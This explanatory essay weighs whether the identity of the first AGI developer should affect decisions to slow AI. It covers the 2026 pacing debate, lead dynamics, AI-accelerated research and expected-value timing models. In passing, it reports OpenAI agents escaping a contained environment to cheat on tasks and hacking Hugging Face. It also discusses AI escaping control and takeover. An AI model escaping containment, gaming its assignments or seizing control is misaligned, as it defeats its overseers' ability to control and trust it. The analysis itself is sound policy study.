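# Does it matter who builds AGI first when deciding whether to slow AI down?

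## What is being asked, and what kinds of delay are there?

People who propose slowing the development of artificial intelligence (AI) usually do so for safety reasons. They think AI systems are gaining abilities faster than researchers are learning to understand and control them, and that a slowdown would give researchers time to catch up. But several companies in at least two countries are competing to build these systems, so a slowdown may also change which of them reaches very powerful AI first. Anyone who thinks one company or government would handle that power much worse than another has a reason to ask who would be ahead when the delay ends.

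Two essays from late 2026 set out the current disagreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, called for slower progress but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. His reasons were AI's benefits, a belief that people can build it safely, and the view that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which models the pace of AI progress, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. He argued that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if the talks fail and China's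 leaders seem determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it can without losing to China (Plan B in the group's AI 2040 scenarios).

Lifland doesn't want China to win either. Much of the dispute is about how long safety work needs. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. If the necessary delay is shorter than the lead, the leading country can slow down alone and still build AGI first. Otherwise, it has to get its rival to slow down too, hold the rival back or accept second place. Lifland interprets Amodei as betting on the shorter delay, but concedes that Amodei never says so outright.

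### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Lifland uses two related milestones. The first is an AI that matches the top humans at AI research and so automates it fully. The second, which is closer to AGI, is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A frontier developer is a company or state project whose models are among the most capable in the world.

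A lead is the time a follower needs to reach the capability the leader has now. People often use the word more loosely. Bauschard (2026) complains about this in the newsletter essay *The Race to What?*, and asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead on, by how much and for how long. Test scores alone don't show how long a lead is. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article for China's state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) cites a Stanford report that puts the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. Converting that gap into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising, and the figure covers only models that outsiders can test.

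Delay is any deliberate slowing of capability progress, from a short waiting period to a halt of many years. "Pacing", the word most people used in 2026, is the mild end of this range. It means slowing frontier progress, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up.

The length of a stoppage can differ a lot from the length of the delay it causes. In November Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model until at least January, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lifland treats the postponement as a six-week stoppage and estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, perhaps slightly more. Research continues during the stoppage, so the postponed run presumably starts with better training methods. Anthropic also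 promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This measure causes more delay per day of waiting because it slows the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Lifland estimates that if developers kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay these milestones by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers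 every incremental improvement. Even so, the estimated delay from the legislative proposal is only months, while Lifland is asking for years.

### Whom a delay binds

A delay can apply to one developer, all the developers in a country or alliance, or all the main rivals in the world. An invented example shows why this matters for the order in which developers reach AGI. Companies A and B are in one country and company C is in another. A is two months ahead of B and eight months ahead of C. All three progress at the same speed unless delayed, and none learns from the others.

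| Who stops for six months | A and B afterwards | Lead of A and B's country over C's |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A ahead by 2 months | 8 months |
| A alone | B ahead by 4 months | 6 months |
| A and B | A ahead by 2 months | 2 months |
| A, B and C | A ahead by 2 months | 8 months |

When a country's leading company stops on its own, a domestic rival is the first to benefit. The country loses only the gap between its best and second-best developers, which here is two months. The main danger of this company-level unilateral delay is that a careful company loses the lead to a less careful one in the same country.

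A delay across a whole country keeps its companies in the same order but reduces its lead over other countries. If A and B stopped for nine months, C would be a month ahead. Relative to other countries, this is still a unilateral delay. Extending it to an alliance prevents an ally's company from moving up, but not a rival outside the alliance. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* adds an objection unrelated to rank. It argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei believes, they extend beyond the coalition's borders, so governance must as well.

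A worldwide delay that freezes everyone in place favors whoever is ahead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently second, so the United States would have to threaten to throttle China's progress to get a mutual deal. A deal could also let the follower catch up, to the leader's disadvantage. Who gains from a worldwide delay therefore depends on its terms.

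The example's weakest assumption is that developers don't learn from each other. American agencies accuse Chinese developers of copying capabilities from American models. To the extent that China's progress depends on such copying, an American halt would slow China too.

Delays also differ in what triggers them. A waiting period depends on the calendar. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett proposed an older scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause together whenever a model fails. Such a pause might never happen, or it might happen repeatedly.

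### The debate of 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than humans' ability to understand and control them, and that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

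Two events made the matter more urgent. Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assignments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon wrote in a post, reproduced in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly.

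Amodei's first essay followed on 12 September. It gave two grounds for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a more capable swarm with the same flaws could, within six to twelve months, take over the entire internet. Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once. The step slows nothing by itself, but it would let rivals verify one another's promises.
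2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Competition law is an obstacle to the second step because it restricts what rivals may agree to. Amodei asked the US government for an antitrust waiver, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with the call the same day, and Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

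Washington was mostly hostile to the proposed slowdown. President Trump told reporters on 13 September that "Whoever wins AI, wins" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us". David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a company frightened by its own models was free to slow down and should stop pretending to need permission. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Sacks also saw in the proposal a hint of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the leading firms. Trump and Johnson were worried about which country leads, while Sacks was worried about which companies would gain. Karpf, a critic with very different politics, shared part of Sacks's suspicion, noting in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to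 slow and arguing that the industry should not be left to police itself.

Beijing's replies were also critical. The essay had warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and had asked for continued limits on chip sales to China. A Global Times editorial called this a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" in remarks carried by Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), but also called for joint work on AI. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry expert whom Qi interviewed, predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Anthropic's steps in November count against that prediction, though Lifland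 estimates that they delayed the company by weeks at most.

Governments took small steps over the autumn, and by the time of his second essay Amodei could point to an American hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a White House accord that favoured embedded evaluators. The second essay turned to legislation, including the waiting period. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, although Lotz reports that OpenAI also called for guardrails.

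### Who might be first, and why it could matter

The first developer of AGI could be a company, which is how most people in the 2026 debate picture it. It could also be a state, through a government project or by taking over a company's work. Several governments could build it in a joint project, so that no member would be ahead of the others. Or several developers could build it within weeks of one another, leaving no clear leader.

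Companies and states are already hard to separate when asking who builds AGI first. In June 2026 the White House used export control law to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks, as Garekar recounts. A company that reached AGI first would be under a government with some power to stop it, so judging the company partly means judging that government.

One reason to care who builds AGI first is that developers differ in how careful they are. Amodei argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. If so, a delay that lets a careless developer take the lead can raise the risk it was supposed to lower. This argument works only if the differences between developers are large compared with what safety requires. Mowshowitz (2026),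 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that they are, calling even the best current practice "woefully inadequate".

Developers may also differ in what they would do with a system that obeys them. This possibility underlies both the worry about authoritarian states and Trump's remark, and it would matter even if every developer were equally careful. Bauschard objects that nobody has shown how a marginal advantage in models would lead to military domination, given how much also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances.

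A careful leader may draw its rivals toward better practices, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". It may also make them hurry, and Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field. States could react more harshly than companies. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each side wants to make sure the other can't establish a technological chokepoint over it. Beijing may see an American lead as such a chokepoint, even if Washington sees it as a source of safety.

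All of this assumes that somebody stays in control. A system could be more capable than its makers and still do what they want, and alignment research aims to build such systems. So Connor Martin goes too far in saying, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, that if models become more capable than the people who design and train them, then "by definition" people can no longer impose their will on them. But nobody has shown that alignment methods will work for superintelligence. If they fail for every developer, the winner's character and intentions stop mattering, and so does any lead lost to a delay. It would still matter whether the delay gave anyone time to find methods that work. Amodei accepts at least part of this reasoning, writing that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

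## Does reaching AGI first give lasting control?

People who care who builds AGI first assume that being first has lasting effects. If a rival catches up within a few months and nothing irreversible happens in between, the world has two developers with AGI, just as it would if they had arrived in the opposite order. A delay that swapped them would then matter little. But if the first developer can turn a short lead into permanent control, the same swap could determine who holds that control. How much it matters who leads therefore depends on how long a lead lasts and what the leader could do with it.

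### From a lead to a decisive advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument for permanent control in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It concerns what he called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination", in the definition that Mateusz quotes in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis. The argument runs as follows:

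1. One project builds AI that can do AI research some months before anyone else does.
2. The AI does more and more of the work of improving itself. Past what Bostrom called the crossover point, it contributes more than its human developers do, and its capability probably grows exponentially.
3. The other projects haven't reached the crossover yet, so the gap widens.
4. The leading system becomes superintelligent while the others are still far weaker. Its makers, or the system itself, then stop anyone from challenging it. Bostrom called the result a singleton: a single authority with no serious rival.

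This could happen even if AI doesn't become superintelligent overnight. Bostrom thought a lead of months might be enough, and that exponential growth would make a decisive advantage more likely "even if the takeoff is not fast" (takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence). In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar argument with specific dates. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence about a year later, which would speed up all of science and technology and so bring a decisive military advantage.

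### What happens to a six-month lead

An invented example shows which parts of the argument matter most. The leader's AI starts to speed up the leader's research today, and the follower will reach the same stage in six months. One unit of progress is what either developer achieves in a month before its AI starts to speed up its research.

If research speed doesn't compound, both developers continue at one unit a month. If it does, a developer makes 12 units of progress in the first six months after passing the starting point, 24 in the next six and 48 in the six after that. Leaks let the follower use everything the leader knew a certain number of months earlier. In the last row, the follower has fewer chips, so past the starting point it progresses half as fast as the leader did at the same level.

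| Research speed | Ideas leak after | Gap after one year | Lead after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Never | 6 units | 6 months |
| Constant | 4 months | 4 units | 4 months |
| Compounds | Never | 24 units | 6 months |
| Compounds | 4 months | 16 units | 4 months |
| Compounds | 1 month | 4 units | 1 month |
| Compounds, follower at half speed | Never | 30 units | 18 months |

With compounding alone, a six-month lead stays six months long, because the follower goes through the same acceleration six months later. But six months comes to represent far more progress. After a year, the follower is behind by what used to be two years of work. The lead grows in calendar time only if the follower is slower than the leader was at the same level, because it has fewer chips or because the leader interferes with it.

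When the leader's ideas leak, its lead can't be longer than the time they take to reach the follower, however fast the leader moves. A short lead can still be valuable if research speed compounds strongly. If ideas take a month to leak, the gap is 4 units after the first year, but it would be 16 after the second if speed kept doubling. If research speed levels off instead, the gap stops growing once the follower reaches the same speed.

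So a decisive advantage needs a large gap within a short window, and a leader that can do something permanent before the window closes.

### Is AI research compounding?

The most direct evidence comes from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. A small METR team spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining research at Anthropic, drawing on internal data and about fifteen interviews. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

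The estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, that index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

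Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is also some evidence that leaks could help rivals, since Anthropic evidently thinks a rival could gain just from reading about how its research is going.

A doubled pace could be a single step up, after which progress continues steadily. Compounding requires the pace to keep rising. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the effect on researchers must already be much larger than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The reasoning goes like this:

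- Capability depends on training compute (the amount of computation used in training) and on the efficiency of the algorithms. Growth in compute didn't speed up, so efficiency has to make up the whole difference. If the two had contributed equally before, efficiency would have to grow three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
- Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times compute. With compute unchanged, discovering things two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
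- Each discovery makes the next one harder, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. After several months at the higher pace, the necessary boost to labour might be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold, which fits. If better models keep increasing the boost, naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But because of diminishing returns, the boost has to keep growing just to hold the pace at double, so by the same calculation, the acceleration could stall.

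*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), a post from the research group Forethought, breaks the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson now thinks that AI adds much more labour than expected, and that effort yields somewhat more progress. The second step is the weakest, because extra labour may achieve little without more compute for experiments. The data rule out only the most extreme version of this bottleneck. A milder version, in which compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, is still plausible. Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion, meaning progress that keeps accelerating until it reaches superintelligence, could "still go either way".

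Others doubt that AI assistance explains much of the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Reasoning models owe much to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what works. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* also finds that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in 2024. If AI assistance had then doubled the pace again, nostalgebraist argues, the best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, and they aren't. Anthropic's speedup may have come later simply because the company adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

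In that case, the acceleration would be evidence against a lasting lead, because it would show a company catching up by a method that a rival had used first. METR saw far more internal data than nostalgebraist and still credits AI with most of the current speed-up, so its view deserves more weight, although its reasons are redacted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the public models alone fit a single jump followed by steady progress. The acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

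OpenAI's data raise a similar problem. In November the company published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, 7.1 times as fast.

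gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes this apparent runaway progress to a backlog of ordinary research, which a company can clear only once. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of research paid off at once in a model codenamed Spud. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss although they came out almost three years apart, which fits this explanation.

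Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability because it leaves out everything that models gain from reinforcement learning (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Broader capability indices don't show the same break in OpenAI's trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a METR hypothesis that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which could hide part of the improvement. Together, the two records make it likely that AI already speeds up AI research substantially in at least one leading company, but they don't yet show that each speed-up leads to a bigger one.

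### No finish line

Even strong compounding gives the leader little time if rivals can copy its work. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition has no finish line, unlike the space race, which had a clear end in the Moon landing. States that compete over AI keep accumulating capabilities, and the leader's discoveries help everyone behind it.

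Arbel and Tokson's main example is OpenAI's o1, the first of its reasoning models, released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about how it worked, but the release showed rivals that the approach was worth pursuing. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Arbel and Tokson also describe other ways rivals can catch up. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Espionage could be faster still, because stealing a finished model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would erase most of a lead overnight.

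The four months between o1 and R1 probably understate how long ideas take to spread, because OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it released o1. A leader that keeps its best models for internal research gives rivals nothing to distil and no public proof that a method works, though spies and departing employees can still carry ideas out. Rivals that learn an idea still need the chips to use it. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, because those technologies depend on factories, capital and know-how that nobody can download. The more frontier AI depends on huge data centers, the more it resembles these cases.

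Arbel and Tokson expect self-improving AI to face diminishing returns and bottlenecks in hardware and electricity. They argue that unless the returns are exponential, competitors will catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves. They wrote in May, before METR's assessment made rapid self-improvement look more plausible. The timing is also less reassuring than they suggest. In the example above, the follower enters the cycle after six months, whatever the returns. Lasting control depends on whether the leader has done something by then that the follower can't undo.

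### What would the winner do?

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen asks advocates of racing what they would do after winning. Suppose the United States reaches AGI a year before China and demonstrates it. China now knows that AGI is possible, has a good idea of how to build it and has every reason to hurry. Branwen's options for that year include hacking Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, seeking a United Nations ban and backing it with air strikes, sharing the technology to buy China off, or enjoying fast economic growth until the Chinese AGIs arrive. Branwen doesn't count asking the AGIs for a better idea as a plan, because they may suggest an option the government has already refused.

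Arbel and Tokson make the same point more bluntly, arguing that the only lasting victory is to disable the rival permanently through conquest, destruction or the threat of annihilation. Bostrom's argument holds only if the leader does something like this, or has an AI that does it unasked.

Mateusz doubts that a government would do this, noting that the United States did not strike Moscow in the 1950s or Pyongyang in the early 2000s, when it had the chance to stop a weaker rival's nuclear program. Even if a government did attack, greater power may not be enough, as the United States found in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. A cyberattack seems less bloody, but Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program, took years to prepare, and China would be a much harder target.

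All these precedents involve tools that people designed and that rivals broadly understood. A superintelligence might find a way to disable a rival's AI program cheaply and without killing anyone, and a government that would never bomb Beijing might agree to that. Mateusz allows that a decisive advantage may be possible in principle, but doubts whether the United States could get one soon enough and use it in a morally acceptable way. China may also act first, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a reason to sabotage the rival's project, or attack, while it still can.

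*Machines of Loving Grace*, an earlier essay by Amodei that Mateusz quotes, gives one of the gentler answers to Branwen. A coalition of democracies would use a lead, even a temporary one, to become militarily superior, while offering AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy. Its adversaries would become increasingly isolated and eventually do better by accepting the offer than by competing. The coalition would have to keep China from catching up for as long as the bargaining lasted, and Amodei relies on chip restrictions for that. Mateusz thinks the restrictions will fail because China is too close behind and can make its own supplies in the long run.

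The leader's problem is worse for capabilities that are dangerous in anyone's hands. Suppose China could build AI with even a small chance of disrupting the American systems that control nuclear weapons. The United States would be in danger even if its own AI could do the same to China more reliably. It would need to keep China's AI below a dangerous level, by force or by treaty. Either way, it would have to verify that China wasn't secretly building more, and methods for detecting hidden AI development are still immature. The same methods would make it easier to agree to slow down before anyone reached AGI, which weakens the case for racing first and negotiating later.

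A leader might also have good reasons to stop others. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) worry that superintelligence could lead to cheap weapons capable of destroying humanity. They suggest that it may be better for some actor to have a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilize the world if necessary, for example by taking central control of the dangerous technology or monitoring for anyone trying to use it. On this view, lasting control could be the best available outcome if the right actor has it.

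### When it matters who is first

Who builds AGI first matters a great deal if research compounds strongly, the leader can keep its secrets for longer than it needs to, and it is able and willing to stop its rivals or hold them to terms. If any of these conditions fails, reaching AGI first does not lead to lasting human control.

An AI that escaped control could take the last step Bostrom describes even if no government were willing to. The outcome would then depend on how careful the AI's developer had been.

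Who builds AGI first matters somewhat if the leader gets months of clear superiority but can't or won't disable its rivals. The leader could repair vulnerable software before rivals' AI can attack it, build defenses, and negotiate from strength. These advantages fade unless the leader turns them into lasting agreements or defenses. This case looks like the best guess on the evidence of late 2026, because AI is speeding up research, ideas seem to spread within months, and nobody has published a convincing plan for stopping China. The stronger case is still a real possibility, and a few more doublings in the pace of research would make it much more likely.

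If research speed levels off and rivals copy each advance within weeks, it hardly matters who reaches AGI first, but it still matters how careful developers are. When several developers reach a dangerous capability at almost the same time, any of them could lose control of it, so the least careful one near the frontier may matter more than the leader.

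## How does the leader's identity enter the case for delay?

Judging a delay means weighing the risk it removes against the cost of any change of leader. A simple expected-value model puts both on one scale. (An expected value is an average over possible outcomes that counts each one in proportion to its probability.)

### The model

Take every developer that might build AGI first, whether a company, a state or a joint project, and estimate three numbers for it:

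- *p*, the chance that it is first
- *s*, the chance that it avoids catastrophe if it is first, where catastrophe means human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI
- *v*, the value of the world it would then shape, on a scale where catastrophe counts as zero

The value of the future is then

V = the sum of *p* × *s* × *v* over all possible leaders − C

where C is the cost of waiting. Work out V with the delay and without it, and the higher figure wins.

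A delay can change V in four ways:

- It lowers the risk if developers use the time for safety work, which raises *s*.
- It can change who leads, which moves probability from one developer's *p* to another's.
- It can change how the leader behaves. A developer in a close race may cut corners, and one with time to prepare may share the benefits more widely, so both *s* and *v* can move.
- It postpones whatever good AGI would do, which is C.

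Much of the 2026 debate can be described in these terms. Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how quickly *s* rises with time. Mowshowitz in effect thinks *s* is low for everyone. Trump's remark about winning concerns *v*.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented. Developer A is ahead and fairly careful, while developer B is behind and less careful. A world shaped by A's AGI is worth 1, and one shaped by B's is worth *u*. For now, the example assumes that waiting itself does no harm.

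| | A is first | A avoids catastrophe | B is first | B avoids catastrophe | Expected value | If *u* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.64 + 0.14*u* | 0.710 |
| A delays alone | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.528 + 0.28*u* | 0.668 |
| Both delay | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.66 + 0.20*u* | 0.760 |

If A delays alone, the expected value changes by 0.14*u* − 0.112, so the delay is an improvement only if *u* is greater than 0.8. Someone who thinks B's world would be half as good as A's should oppose it, and someone who thinks it would be 90 percent as good should support it, even if they agree on every probability in the table.

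At *u* = 0.5, A's extra safety adds 0.064 (a 0.8 chance of being first, times an improvement of 0.08). But the delay also moves a 0.2 chance of being first from A, whose lead is now worth 0.88, to B, whose lead is worth only 0.35. That shift subtracts 0.106, so the net effect is a loss of 0.042.

The same arithmetic gives the largest drop in its chance of being first that A can accept in return for this safety gain:

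| Value of B's world (*u*) | Largest acceptable drop in A's chance of being first |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 percentage points |
| 0.5 | 12 points |
| 0.8 | 20 points |
| 1 | 36 points |

Even when *u* is 1, the limit is 36 points, because B is still more likely to cause a catastrophe. The leader's identity doesn't matter only if *s* × *v* is the same for every developer. *v* depends on who is judging. An official in B's country might set *u* at 1.5, which would make A's unilateral delay a clear gain, from 0.85 to 0.948.

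The table also assumes that B behaves the same way however close the race is. If B rushes because its chances of winning have improved, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe drops from 0.7 to 0.6, A's delay is worthwhile only if *u* exceeds 1.12. If B instead copies A's precautions and that chance rises to 0.8, the threshold falls to 0.62. B's response depends partly on enmity, meaning how much B loses if a rival wins safely.

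The coordinated delay does much better, since both developers become safer and their order hardly changes. It beats no delay for any *u* above −1/3, so it would be worthwhile even if B's world were somewhat worse than extinction. The difficulty is getting B to agree. If A pauses first, as Lifland wants the United States to do, B may join the delay or leave A to delay alone. At *u* = 0.5, starting the pause is worthwhile if the chance that B agrees is at least 46 percent. That threshold would be lower if A resumed development when talks failed, because A would then lose less.

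The model assumes that being first is decisive. If leads don't last, the two worlds become more alike and *u* moves toward 1. A's *s* should also account for the chance that a careless follower's AGI causes a catastrophe later, so a delay that makes only A safer is worth less than it seems. Nobody can estimate these inputs to two decimal places, so the example is useful mainly for showing how small a change in them reverses the answer.

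### What waiting costs

So far C has been zero. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out what people would lose by waiting if only those already alive count, which he calls a person-affecting stance. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse aging. He therefore thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

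His simplest model is a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. With it, they would face the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds for as long as they lived, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any *x* below about 97 percent. This limit depends heavily on how many years superintelligence would add. If it added only 20, the limit would be 33 percent.

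Hardly anyone proposes never building it, so Bostrom then lets the risk fall as safety research advances, and asks how long to wait. The rule that comes out of his formula is to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1 in 40), m₁ is the rate afterwards (1 in 1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the threshold is about 19 percent. Below that, another year of research saves fewer expected lives than another year of ordinary deaths costs. These are some of the best waiting times tabulated in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

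| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

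The waits are longest when safety research moves at an intermediate speed, because waiting achieves little if the research is very slow, and the work is soon done if it is very fast.

Some of Bostrom's refinements to the basic model greatly change how long it is best to wait. If the initial risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is zero in the basic model. It rises to 29 years if people discount the future by 3 percent a year, returns to zero if life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and becomes 4.4 years if people are also moderately averse to risk. The best date also varies from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off would mean launching sooner.

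He also doubts that safety research advances at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and use it to help them. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 percent a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about three and a half months, then at 25 percent for a year, and then slowly. If the initial risk is 20 percent, the best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months. If the decision-maker can also bring AGI forward, it is best to get it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. If the initial risk is 80 percent, hurrying is no longer worthwhile in this scenario.

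Bostrom summarizes the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning moving quickly to AGI, then being ready to slow down before using it at full scale. He stresses that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy.

### One developer and no rivals

In Bostrom's models, one actor chooses the launch date and nobody else can launch first. In the terms used above, there is one possible leader, with *p* equal to 1. The models include the reduction in risk and what is lost by waiting, but not a change of leader or how a rival's presence affects the leader's conduct. Bostrom mentions that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but puts such questions outside the paper's scope.

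That assumption matters most for the pause after AGI. A developer can pause for 1.3 years only if it is at least that far ahead or its rivals stop too. Bostrom estimates that current leads are a few months. A lead of three and a half months would still cover the most productive period of the pause, which removes about 30 percent of the remaining risk in the scenario above. But a leader that hurries and then has no time to pause launches at a risk of 20 percent. After five years of ordinary safety work, the risk would have been about 15 percent even without a pause.

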